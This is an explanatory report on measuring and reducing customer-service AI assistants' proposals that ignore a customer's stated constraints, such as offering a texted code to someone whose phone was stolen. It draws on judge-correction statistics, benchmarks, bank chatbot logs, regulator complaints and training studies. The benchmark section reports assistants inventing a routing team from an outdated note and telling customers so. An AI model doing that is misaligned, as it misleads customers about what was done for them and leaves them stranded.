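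The question about pairs is the hardest to answer. If the assistant fails to infer that the authenticator app was on the stolen phone, a judge built on a similar model may miss this too and mark the proposal as acceptable. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the judge the same list of requirements that human coders use, including that the authenticator app needs the registered phone.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

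Suppose a detector built this way examines the 2,400 conversations with a constraint and flags 312, or 13%. Some flags will be wrong, and the detector will have missed some failures. Its *sensitivity* is the share of conversations with an infeasible proposal that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of conversations without one that it does not flag. The operator estimates both by having people code a set of conversations that the detector has also judged.

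Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the two ways in which a conversation can get a flag:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

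With an illustrative sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95, the estimate is (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.75, or about 10.7%, which is 256 conversations. The detector would catch about 205 of them, miss 51, and wrongly flag about 107 of the other 2,144, giving the original total of 312 flags. About a third of the flags are false, so a single flag doesn't prove that a customer had a bad time.

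The estimate depends heavily on specificity, because most conversations contain no failure and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 312 flags would give a true rate of only 4.3%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 would change the estimate much less, to 12.3%. In the booking study, GPT-4o without examples detected frustration with a specificity of 0.83. A detector with that specificity would flag 17% of conversations even if the assistant never failed. If it flagged only 13%, the formula would give a negative rate, which would mean that the specificity measured on the checked conversations didn't apply to the live ones.

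Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. If people had coded 200 conversations with an infeasible proposal and 200 without, the 95% interval around the 10.7% estimate would run from about 6% to 14%. Coding 800 without an infeasible proposal instead of 200 would narrow it to about 8% to 13%. The people coding should therefore spend much of their time on conversations without one.

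The coded set doesn't need the same proportion of failures as live traffic, but the detector must make errors at the same rate on both, a condition that is easy to break. Michael and colleagues looked for frustrated patients among more than 2,000 calls by picking calls with low satisfaction ratings or an explicit complaint about talking to a machine. This was a sensible way to find rare cases, but they warn that their rates don't reflect how common frustration is. A bank that chose its failures this way would test the detector mostly on failures that users rated poorly or complained about, and would overestimate how many of the others it catches.

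*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the corrected figures become fragile as the detector gets worse. Their variance grows with the inverse square of (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That quantity is 0.75 in the example, and if it fell to 0.25, the variance would be nine times as large. A comparison between two models can even rank them in the wrong order. An operator that replaces its assistant should therefore recheck the detector on the new assistant's conversations, since the new assistant may phrase its proposals differently.

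### Customers who leave without a word

The last customer on the coding sheet stopped writing after the assistant offered to post a code to an empty house. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), which models text conversations at a telecommunications company, notes that customers may also leave temporarily at any point to look something up or do something else.

Existing studies treat silence in incompatible ways. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of text-based crisis counselling, counts a conversation as unsuccessful if the person in crisis disengages. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a grading guide that counts a customer who shows no dissatisfaction at the end of a call as having had a positive or neutral experience. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) treats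 the outcome as unknown. In 49 of its 67 episodes, the user wrote nothing relevant after getting advice, and the paper does not treat the absence of reported purchases as a conversion rate of 0%.

For a bank, "unknown" is the most accurate label for a hang-up. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues point out that frustrated users may carry on and others may hang up for unrelated reasons. The coding procedure avoids most of this problem because it is based on the assistant's proposal. An offer to text a stolen phone is infeasible whether or not the customer complains, so the first two rates include customers who leave silently.

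The repeat rate can't include customers who never correct the assistant. Suppose customers correct it in 120 of the 256 failed conversations, once each, and it makes the same kind of mistake again in 48 of those 120. The repeat rate is 40%, but it doesn't measure how the assistant would have answered the other 136 customers if they had corrected it. The bank should publish the number of these silent customers beside the rate. It could also check whether they phoned or visited a branch over the next few days, which would reveal some of the failures that can't be seen in the chat log.

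### Agreement between coders, and privacy

People who code the same conversation don't always agree. Researchers usually report how much they agree with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For frustration, the three experts in the booking study reached 0.48, and the pairs of annotators in the study of clinical calls reached between 0.67 and 0.78.

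When failures are rare, raw percentage agreement can make the coding look more reliable than it is. If two people each marked 10% of proposals as infeasible completely at random, they would still agree on about 82% of them, because both would leave most proposals unmarked. An operator should therefore calculate kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, separately for each coding step. Coders will probably agree on whether a texted code needs a phone, but disagree on whether "I can't really get to a branch" states a constraint. If most of the disagreement comes from such statements, the operator can calculate the rates with and without the unclear cases to show how much the result depends on them.

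Transcripts also contain private details about thefts, illnesses and debts. Michael and colleagues used only calls from patients who had agreed at the start that researchers could use their data, and anonymised the recordings. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also obtained consent and anonymised their data, and they reworded every example so that no published sentence matched a real one. Requiring consent can skew the sample, because people who agree may differ from people who refuse. A customer whose phone has just been stolen, for example, may be less willing than usual to share anything. Careless anonymising can also delete the constraint that the study needs to measure. "I'm in hospital in Leeds until the 30th" should become "I'm in hospital until the end of the month" rather than being blacked out.

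Neither company's conversations are open to other researchers. Outsiders could check an operator's figures only if the operator kept suitable records and gave them access. Some proposed rules would require operators to keep such records.

### Tests with simulated customers

Testing with simulated customers, where one language model plays the customer and another plays the assistant, avoids the privacy problem. The tester also knows in advance what each customer can't do. Operators already run such tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing changes to customer-service assistants in simulation, then confirming the benefits in live experiments.

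The live experiments are necessary because simulated customers don't behave like real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated customers are more polite and ask more questions. Simulation also underestimated success with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), changing only the model that played the user raised the same assistant's average score from 0.644 to 0.796. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner was about equally pleased with an assistant that delivered the images and one that delivered only prompts for making them. A customer that easy to please may never write "I just told you my phone was stolen", so simulations are better for counting infeasible proposals than for learning whether people would object to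 them.

Three recent tests come close to the locked-out customer's situation, but each measures something different.

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) contains 668 support tickets, mostly for an imaginary airline and an imaginary AI company. Models build a support assistant from the company's documents, and the assistant then handles simulated customers, who behave in 14 different ways. Software checks the company's records to see whether the assistant took the right actions. Ordinary cooperative customers got the right result 66% of the time. Customers who gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message got the right result less than half as often, because assistants tended to issue a payout or change a ticket before the correction arrived. Since only the final records count, an assistant could still pass after twice offering to text a code to a customer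 who had said they couldn't receive texts, as long as it then found a remedy that worked.

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants handle users' constraints. Simulated people in Indiana need food, housing or other help, and may be free only on Friday mornings, have no photo ID or need a walk-in service. The assistant searches a database of 3,971 real services and recommends one for each need. The test scores separately whether the assistant searched with exactly the right requirements and whether it recommended the right service. GPT-5.4 did best on the requirements, with 38.75% of 240 conversations fully correct, and Qwen3.7-Max did best on the recommendation, with 67.5%. All seven models recommended the right service more often than they searched with the right requirements. An assistant can therefore recommend the right service after losing track of a constraint,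 and a test that scores only the recommendation won't detect this.

In half of the conversations, no service matches what the user first asks for. The user would accept a different place, time or way of getting in touch, but says so only if the assistant asks after a search finds nothing. Every model did worse on these conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of correct recommendations fell from 85% to 38%. But a requirement that the user drops when asked is a preference, so these conversations mainly test whether an assistant asks about flexibility before giving up.

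In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate hard customer-service tasks automatically. Their method starts from a sequence of actions in a company's systems and builds a customer's story around it. A model then makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative, and adds misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 94% on an older set of tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and between 34% and 61% on the new ones.

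The designers of all three tests took care that every task has a correct ending:

| Test | How the designers ensure it |
|---|---|
| *Context2Agent Bench* | A scripted program that follows the rules completes every ticket, and people check that each has a single correct result |
| *HoosierHelp* | Each need has exactly one matching service, which the user can reach once any alternative comes out |
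| *TASTE* | Another model has to complete the task with the help of partial hints, or the task is regenerated or replaced |

These checks are good practice, because when a task is impossible, somebody has usually made a mistake in writing it. In a trial on older tasks, 100% of the airline tasks and 97% of the shop tasks that passed the check by Keren and colleagues were sound. But a task in which the customer has no phone, no passport and no way to reach a branch looks just like a faulty one. In *TASTE*, the model with the hints would fail to let the customer in, and the method would discard the task. *HoosierHelp* doesn't allow the correct answer, because the assistant can end a conversation properly only by recommending a service.

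*Context2Agent Bench* comes closest to testing the case of a customer with no remaining options, because its tickets can end correctly with a handoff. In one variant, Devanathan and colleagues deleted the rule saying which team handles exports of audit logs, so the assistant should have left the team field alone or passed the case to a person. Assistants from six of the seven builder models failed every such ticket. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in an outdated note, and told customers so. The gap was in the company's documents rather than in what the customer could do, but a stranded bank customer faces the same risk that the assistant will make up a route where none exists.

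A bank could test for that directly by taking a solvable case and removing the last remedy that works. The simulated customer would say that they are abroad and no longer have their phone or passport. The assistant would pass only if it said it had nothing left to offer and handed the case to a person.

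## How often does it happen in customer service?

Infeasible proposals happen in real customer service, but the evidence is too indirect to show how often. It comes mainly from 2017 logs from one bank's chatbot, complaints to a US regulator, and surveys. These sources don't separate infeasible proposals from other failures, and they probably miss many.

### A bank's chatbot in 2017

The most detailed figures are old. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) studied three months of conversations between customers and a large Taiwanese digital bank's chatbot on Facebook Messenger. It was an older type of chatbot that used IBM software to sort messages by intent. It never asked customers for personal details, so it could only give general help with things like exchange rates, credit cards and home loans. Customers couldn't use it to get back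 into an account, so it rarely had reason to offer a texted code to someone without a phone.

The researchers examined the logs one exchange at a time, with each exchange made up of a customer's message and the chatbot's reply. They coded whether the message was about something the bank's service covered, and whether the conversation then moved forward. It counted as progress if a customer asked for information and received it, or if a customer gave a detail the chatbot had asked for and the chatbot went on to the next step. Two coders revised their list of codes on a tenth of the data until they agreed well (a kappa of 0.80), then divided up the rest.

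They left out small talk and other messages outside the bank's services, which made up 5.5% of exchanges. They also left out exchanges where they couldn't tell whether the customer had typed or clicked a button. After these and some smaller exclusions, they had 17,136 exchanges with 1,685 users.

The conversation failed to progress in 1,607 exchanges, or 9.4%. Customers clicked a button in almost two thirds of exchanges, and 0.4% of those failed, compared with 25% of the exchanges in which they typed. Some exchanges failed after customers typed the words on a button, with a question mark added, instead of clicking it. Most failures came when customers asked for something. Based on the published shares, about 20% of requests failed, compared with about 2% of exchanges in which customers supplied information.

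Li and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 types by pairing six kinds of message with two kinds of error. The chatbot either mistook the message for something else or said it didn't understand and asked the customer to rephrase.

| What the customer was doing | Chatbot mistook the message | Chatbot didn't recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing something the chatbot should have been able to handle | 43.0% | 45.2% |
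| Adding an explanation to an earlier message | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Sending an unfinished message | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Finishing an unfinished message | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Staying on a topic the chatbot had left | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Starting the subject again | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The second row comes closest to the case of the locked-out customer. Someone might write "I can't log in" and then, in a separate message, "my phone was stolen". The chatbot answered each message as soon as it arrived, so it would have treated the theft as a new request. These failures made up about 4% of the total, or around 66 exchanges in three months. Staying on an old topic accounted for around 27 exchanges and included going back to correct an earlier answer, which resembles a repair.

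The rate of infeasible proposals could be higher than 9.4%. Although that figure includes many failures unrelated to constraints, it may leave out infeasible proposals that looked like ordinary answers. If a chatbot recognises a login question and gives the standard instructions, a coder could reasonably record progress, even though the first step needs a phone the customer no longer has.

### What the bank's customers did next

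After a failure, customers gave up or changed the subject about twice as often as they tried again.

| Response to a failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed the subject, then came back to it | 27.2% |
| Stopped using the chatbot for more than ten days | 17.6% |
| Dropped the subject for more than ten days | 13.5% |
| Left for between 30 minutes and ten days | 6.7% |
| Rephrased the message | 8.8% |
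| Added words | 6.7% |
| Repeated the same words | 5.8% |
| Asked something else about the same subject | 5.5% |
| Removed words | 4.8% |
| Made some other change, such as correcting a word or switching language | 3.6% |

Of these reactions, repeating the same words is the closest to "I just told you my phone was stolen", and it followed only about one failure in 17. If customers of today's assistants behave similarly, an operator that finds failures by looking for people repeating themselves will miss most of them.

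Of the customers who stopped using the chatbot for more than ten days, 45% did so right after a single failure, and 90% after no more than three in a row. The risk of leaving rose from 14.9% at the first failure to 25.9% at a second consecutive one. The risk fell sharply after four consecutive failures, probably because only very patient people were left. The last thing people tried before leaving was more often rewording a message than changing the subject.

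Customers were especially likely to leave when the chatbot didn't recognise an explanation they had added. More than half then stayed away for over ten days. The share was roughly half as large when the chatbot mistook the explanation for something else. It is odd that admitting failure would drive away more people than giving a wrong answer, but the difference may not be real, because the figures rest on only about 40 and 26 exchanges respectively.

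Users who stay away aren't always frustrated, either. The average user had only 1.7 sessions, so some of these people would have left anyway. Others may have found what they needed on the bank's website or at a branch. The ten-day limit is reasonable, because 79.5% of the users who returned after quitting a conversation did so within that time.

### What a language model changes

In about 53% of the failures in 2017, the chatbot didn't recognise the message. Such failures are probably much rarer in assistants built on a language model, because it can respond sensibly to a much wider range of wordings and can read two short messages together.

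The remaining failures are harder to find. The old chatbot sent a stock apology when it could not interpret a message, and anyone with access to the logs could search for that sentence. A language model that has lost track of the theft may instead write a clear, friendly explanation of how to enter a texted code. A coder who reads only that exchange would see a relevant answer to a question about logging in.

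Newer assistants also give customers more opportunities to state constraints. In the Taiwanese logs, most exchanges were clicks on options that the bank had written, which gave customers no way to mention a stolen phone, for example. Customers who are invited to describe their problem will mention thefts, hospital stays and trips abroad. If the assistant also handles fraud or account recovery, as the NatWest assistant described earlier does in part, those facts will matter more often. So a modern assistant may make more infeasible proposals than the 2017 chatbot did, even though it probably understands far more of what customers type.

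### Complaints to regulators

Complaints are the clearest evidence that the failure happens. In one complaint quoted in the CFPB's 2023 report, a debt collector's chat kept telling a customer with no account to log in. This is almost exactly an infeasible proposal as defined here. The complaint dates from June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

The report draws on complaints and on a review of the market, and it says that complaints "increasingly describe" problems with chatbots. It doesn't say how many. For doom loops, it says only that "several customers" had complained. It quotes eight complaints in its discussion of chatbots that can't solve complex problems, block access to staff or break down:

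- One customer heard twice that the bank would open a dispute, and it didn't.
- One got only answers copied from a page of frequently asked questions.
- One had no account and was told to log in.
- One went round in circles while trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due.
- One couldn't reach a person about money the company was holding.
- One couldn't find out why a mortgage lender was unable to see a credit report that the chatbot said was unfrozen.
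- One found that the app's chatbot kept asking which account the question was about.
- One saw a chat window that never got past the typing screen.

Only the third example clearly involves a stated constraint. The repeated question about accounts was probably a software fault, and the "agents" in the dispute may well have been people. One in eight is not an estimate of how often this happens, because the CFPB chose these examples to illustrate different problems.

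Dividing complaints by conversations would greatly underestimate the rate, because hardly anyone reports a bad chat to a federal agency. According to the same report, nearly 32 million customers had used Erica, Bank of America's chatbot, in over a billion interactions by October 2022. If one in a thousand of those interactions had contained an infeasible proposal, that bank alone would have had more than a million.

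Changes in the number of complaints can also mislead. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). These complaints cover all kinds of financial products, and the agency blames the increase on abuse of the portal by credit repair firms and social media influencers, so the increase is not a reliable measure of service quality. A CFPB blog post on chatbot complaints now carries a notice that its information may be outdated.

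More recent complaints often concern a slightly different problem. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026) describes a woman who contacted PayPal after hackers emptied her account. The assistant, which introduced itself as generative AI, said it couldn't process her request and asked if she wanted to talk to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times. She was stuck in a loop, but she had said nothing that ruled out talking to a person, so a coder wouldn't count the offer as an infeasible proposal. The fault was probably in the connection between the chat and the staff.

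### The research behind New York's proposed rule

According to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection cited new research when it proposed its rule against doom loops. The research came from Protect Borrowers, which campaigns on household debt, and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy.

A city can justify a rule by showing that businesses trap some customers, without knowing what share they trap. Estimating that share requires a random sample of all conversations, and usually only the operators have access to those. An outside group can collect complaints or test chatbots, but people who complain are not typical, and testers choose which problems to present. A test in which every tester claims to have lost their phone could measure how an assistant treats such customers, but not how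 many customers are in that position.

Public comments on the rule have the same limitation. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* describes an anonymous commenter who yelled at a pharmacy's automated phone system for more than four minutes and would rather spend three hours in a sweltering traffic jam than return a missed call from the pharmacy. People whose pharmacy answered promptly had little reason to write in.

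### Surveys

Surveys include people who never complain, but they usually ask about feelings and memories rather than particular conversations. In June 2026 Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, published a poll that asked 1,001 US adults to rank their main frustrations with customer service. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 25.9% ranked "talking to a bot that doesn't understand me" first, while 22.8% chose "long hold times" and 13.4% chose "being transferred multiple times".

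The 25.9% is the share of people who dislike this more than the other frustrations on the list, not a measure of how often it happens. Someone could put it first after one infuriating chat in 2024 and twenty good ones since, or get an infeasible proposal every week and still rank waiting on hold higher. The wording also covers much more than constraints, including bots that can't make out a caller's accent. Even the order of the top two is uncertain, because a gap of three percentage points could easily arise by chance in a random sample of 1,001 people.

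A company selling better bots benefits if the public dislikes the current ones and would welcome an improvement, though Tangermann finds the results striking from a company that builds such systems. The poll also found that 85% of people would be very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. The company's interest doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to look closely at which questions the company chose to ask.

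Survey figures also tend to grow as people retell them. The article says that more than half of Americans admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and that 43.9% of those yelled "human" or "person" on the phone. That would be over a fifth of all Americans, but the summary line above the article says "most Americans" yell.

Surveys can produce much worse numbers than logs. The CFPB cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a person after the chatbot failed them, but it gives neither the sample size nor the sponsor. The Taiwanese chatbot failed in 9.4% of exchanges. Part of the gap arises because the survey counts people rather than exchanges. The Taiwanese chatbot's users averaged about ten exchanges each. If every user had exactly ten and failures occurred at random, about 63% of users would have had at least one failure.

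A survey figure is usually too high to use as a failure rate per conversation, because people remember bad experiences better than dull ones, and one bad experience in a year is enough for a "yes". Surveys also miss some failures, because a customer who waits for a code that can't arrive may blame the phone network and never mention the assistant.

### Containment rates

Operators know their containment rates precisely, but counting every conversation that reached an employee as a failure would include some in which the assistant did nothing wrong and miss others in which it failed. An assistant should hand the case over when it recognises that it has nothing to offer a customer without a phone, passport or nearby branch, even though this lowers containment. Customers who ask for a person straight away also lower it. Meanwhile, a customer who gives up after being offered a useless code counts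 as contained under the loose definition.

Suppose two banks' assistants each make an infeasible proposal to 100 of every 1,000 customers. The first bank connects anyone who asks for a person, and 300 customers reach one. The second hides the option, and only 100 do. Their loose containment rates are 70% and 90%, although the assistants are equally bad at keeping track of what customers say. Treating every handoff as a failure would triple the first bank's apparent failure rate, from 10% to 30%. It would give the correct 10% for the second bank, but only by coincidence, because many of the 100 customers who reached a person may not be among those who received an infeasible proposal.

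If an operator then makes its human staff even harder to reach, containment will rise again while more customers are stuck. The operator has a financial reason to do this. The CFPB quotes an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction compared with a human agent.

Counting customers who come back soon would reveal some of these false successes. The New York proposal would make businesses count interactions with people who had used the same system in the previous 72 hours, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly. But a customer may come back with a new question, and one who was offered a useless code may go to a branch instead of returning to the chat.

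### How wide the range is

To estimate the share of all conversations in which an assistant proposes something the user has said they cannot do, we need to know how often assistants make a proposal after a user states a constraint, and how often those proposals violate it. The 2017 logs, the complaints and the surveys contain neither number.

If we guess, for illustration, that 2% to 20% of conversations contain a constraint and that the assistant fails in 2% to 30% of those, the overall failure rate would be between 0.04% and 6%. For a bank with 40,000 conversations a month, that is between 16 and 2,400 failures.

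The first number should depend heavily on the type of service. Customers asking about exchange rates seldom need to mention what they can't do, but people reporting a theft or trying to recover an account often will. The second number depends more on the assistant. Given the difficult tests described earlier, a rate near zero seems optimistic for long conversations in which customers mention facts in passing, but many bank chats are short and begin with the customer reporting the theft. A bank could therefore have a low average failure rate across all its chats and a high one among customers who have lost their phones.

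## What makes an assistant better at tracking constraints?

An assistant tracks constraints better when separate software keeps a list of them and uses it to decide what the assistant may propose. Reminding the model of the constraints helps less, because models often repeat a constraint correctly and then break it. Most of the evidence concerns rules about form, such as word limits, and much of it comes from small models.

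### Keeping a list outside the conversation

The simplest remedy is a written list of the user's constraints, which software stores outside the conversation and gives to the model at every turn. The theft then stays in view even if the operator trims the transcript. A bank can go further if it also has a list of what each remedy requires. A program can compare the two lists and work out the remaining options itself. For the locked-out customer, the result might change like this:

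| Remedy | Requires | "My phone was stolen" | "I'm abroad until the 30th" | "I've got my phone back" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | Phone | Ruled out | Ruled out | Available |
| Authenticator app | Phone | Ruled out | Ruled out | Available |
| Branch visit | Being in the country | Available | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Posted code | Being at home | Available | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Video check | Passport and a laptop | Available | Available | Available |

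The last message withdraws a constraint. If it stayed on the list, the assistant would keep steering the customer away from texted codes, which now work. The software should mark the entry as withdrawn instead of deleting it, because a thief could type the same message. An employee reviewing the case can then see that the customer was without the phone for a while, and the bank may want another check before it texts a code.

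Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, tested a system of this kind, called ReBIND, on programming tasks. A user asks for a Python function, then for several helper functions, which can be empty. The user then makes an unrelated request and cancels one helper. The model writes the program, and a checker looks for the cancelled helper. The small model Qwen3-8B still included it in 1.1% of programs when the user had asked for two helpers, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Occasionally it did so right beside a comment stating that it had removed the function.

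ReBIND records every requirement, marks the cancelled ones, and compiles the rest into a new numbered list, which the model receives instead of the conversation. With this method, the cancelled helper appeared in none of 2,968 programs.

ReBIND used about 1.5 times as much text per finished task, counting what the model read and wrote. In one comparison, 6% of its programs were in a form the checker couldn't read, compared with 0.2% without ReBIND. Two stronger models never included the cancelled helper in about 600 programs each, even without the list, so an operator with a better model might gain nothing on this task. The test covered only code, with instructions in Chinese.

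A bank could not easily replace the whole conversation with a list, because anything the software failed to record would be lost. It would probably give the model both, which seems to work less well than the list alone.

### Why a reminder is not enough

At each turn, Laban and colleagues repeated everything the user had said so far. This raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 65.3, closing about 18% of the gap to the 93.0 it scored when it received the whole instruction at once. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, repetition closed about 31% of the gap.

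Repeating old messages leaves the model to work out which details still apply. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) removed that difficulty by supplying a perfect summary of what the user currently wanted. GPT 5.5 answered 80% of 100 database questions correctly when it received each as a single request. Its score fell to 65% when the user worked through two other tasks first, and adding the summary raised it to 75%. The remaining gap of five questions could be chance.

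The same study suggests that a list would help most when the user switches tasks. After each turn of a maths conversation, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 what the user now wanted. It was right 96% of the time after the user had changed two details, but only 82% after the user had switched tasks twice. A customer who reports a theft, asks about a replacement card and then returns to logging in, for example, has switched tasks twice.

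Even a model that knows the constraints can break them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed requirements, such as limits on resources. A simulated user then pressed for improvements with messages like "Make it more novel". When asked, the models restated the briefs with 97.3% accuracy. Yet in many conversations the final proposal stretched or broke a requirement the model had just restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Both figures were higher with a stricter judge. Most of these cases were stretches rather than violations.

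Kruthof also had the models restate the brief at two points during the conversation. The failure rate for Qwen3-235B fell from 55% to 36%, but Llama's fell only from 93% to 92%. A bank would therefore have to test whether restating the brief helps its own model.

### Teaching a model to keep its own list

A model could in principle write the list itself, so the operator wouldn't need to build separate software. *StateWise* first tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), could do this without extra training. In 240 scripted conversations, the user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. Without a list, the model followed 79% of the rules in force overall, but the rate fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth.

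Asking the assistant to write out the current rules before each answer made it do worse. It respected only 59% of them and obeyed withdrawn rules more often. Only 0.3% of its lists were completely correct. It left rules out, confused one kind with another, invented rules from the subject of the task, and never listed any rule as withdrawn.

The researchers then trained the model in three stages:

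1. They trained it on examples of two skills, summarising a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn rules, and answering in accordance with such a list.
2. The model wrote lists and answers for new conversations. The researchers kept a turn only if the list was exactly right and the answer obeyed every active rule and no withdrawn one. They trained the model further on these turns.
3. They showed the model pairs of its own answers to the same message. In most pairs, one answer obeyed a withdrawn rule and the other was correct, and training made the correct one more likely. In the rest, the worse answer broke an active rule.

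The first stage taught the model to record the rules, but not to act on the record. After that stage, 98% of its lists were exactly right on the kinds of rule used in training, but it obeyed withdrawn rules 28% of the time, up from 11%. The second stage barely changed this. The third stage sharply reduced how often the model obeyed withdrawn rules, although it did not make the lists more accurate.

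| | Before training | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kinds of rule used in training** | | | |
| Lists exactly right | Not measured | 92% | 89% |
| Withdrawn rules obeyed | 11.0% | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| **Test with some new kinds of rule** | | | |
| Lists exactly right | Not measured | 51% | 50% |
| Withdrawn rules obeyed | 13.0% | 24.6% | 9.4% |
| Active rules respected | 80% | 85% | 83% |
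| Conversations with no errors | 29% | 33% | 37% |

In the first two stages, the model trained only on good answers. It got better at obeying rules in general, apparently including rules the user had withdrawn. The third stage was the first to include examples of what to avoid. When that stage used only the pairs about active rules and left out those about withdrawn ones, the model obeyed withdrawn rules even more often, at 28.4%.

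Obeying a withdrawn rule resembles a bank's assistant refusing to text a code after the customer has recovered the phone. Proposing something the customer cannot do is more like breaking a rule still in force. The training helped much less with this second kind of error, raising the share of active rules respected from 80% to 83%. Giving the untrained model a correct list of active rules at every turn raised it to 88%. An accurate list supplied from outside may therefore do more than this training to prevent infeasible proposals, which are the locked-out customer's main problem.

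That list was perfect because the researchers had scripted every change, whereas a bank's software would have to extract the constraints from what customers type. Larger models may be able to do this, since they restated the research briefs accurately. But the requirements in those briefs were explicit, and a theft that a customer mentions while apologising for typos is easier to miss.

The training also lowered the model's score on a general test of following instructions by 6.5 percentage points. Blending the trained and untrained models recovered most of this loss but removed the improvement on withdrawn rules. The method has been tried only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on rules about form, so it may not work for larger models or for facts about a customer's life.

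### How a list can backfire

*StateWise* also tested a list that included the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. The untrained model obeyed withdrawn rules 13% of the time with no list, 14.8% with a list of only the active rules, and 38% with the withdrawn rules listed under that heading. Naming a rule probably draws the model's attention to it and makes the model more likely to act on it, even when the surrounding words forbid this.

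A bank could make the same mistake by giving its assistant a list headed "Do not offer", with "text a code" as the first entry. The assistant would then read the words "text a code" before every reply.

Telling a model not to say something works worst when the model was already likely to say it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model questions with a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of its answers when the word's original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. In 27% of the failures, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely. In the rest, it lowered the probability too little or not at all. A texted code is probably the first thing a model would suggest to someone who can't log in, so a ban would be least reliable there.

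Mentioning a withdrawn rule doesn't always backfire. When Zhu added one sentence noting that the user had cancelled a helper function, the share of programs that included the function fell from 13.5% to 8.7%. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made no clear difference, while a sentence telling the model what to do instead lowered the share to 4.7%. It is hard to tell why *StateWise* got a different result, because it repeated its heading with every user message and also used different tasks.

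None of these experiments tested remedies that a customer can't use. The withdrawn rules are an imperfect comparison, because the user had originally asked for them, whereas nobody asked for a texted code. It is probably safest to give the model the customer's circumstances and the remaining options, such as "The customer has no phone. Offer a video check." The software can keep a list of the ruled-out remedies without showing it to the model.

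### Finding the interpretation that was wrong

A list can also contain mistakes. If the assistant records "can't leave the house" when the customer meant only that the branch was too far away, it will wrongly reject every remedy that involves going out. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* presents a method called Loci for finding such mistakes after the user rejects a proposal.

Suppose the assistant has drawn three conclusions:

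1. From "my phone was stolen", it concluded that no text can reach the customer.
2. From "I can't really get to a branch", it concluded that the customer can't go anywhere in person.
3. From "I'm on my sister's laptop", it concluded that the customer can't make a video call.

The only remedy that fits all three conclusions is a posted code, and the customer says that won't work. If one of the bank's other remedies would work, at least one of the conclusions must be wrong. For each remedy, Loci identifies which conclusions would have to be wrong for that remedy to be right.

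If exactly one conclusion is wrong, this comes down to counting. The first conclusion is the only obstacle to one remedy, a code texted to a replacement SIM. The second is the only obstacle to three: a branch visit, a check at a post office and a visit to the bank's mobile van. The third is the only obstacle to one, the video check. In general, if conclusion *i* is the only obstacle to *N<sub>i</sub>* remedies, and these numbers add up to *N*, then:

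probability that conclusion *i* is wrong = *N<sub>i</sub>* / *N*

The second conclusion is therefore wrong with probability 3/(1 + 3 + 1) = 3/5, and each of the others with probability 1/5. This assumes that at the start every remedy was equally likely to be the right one, and that the assistant was equally reliable each time it drew a conclusion.

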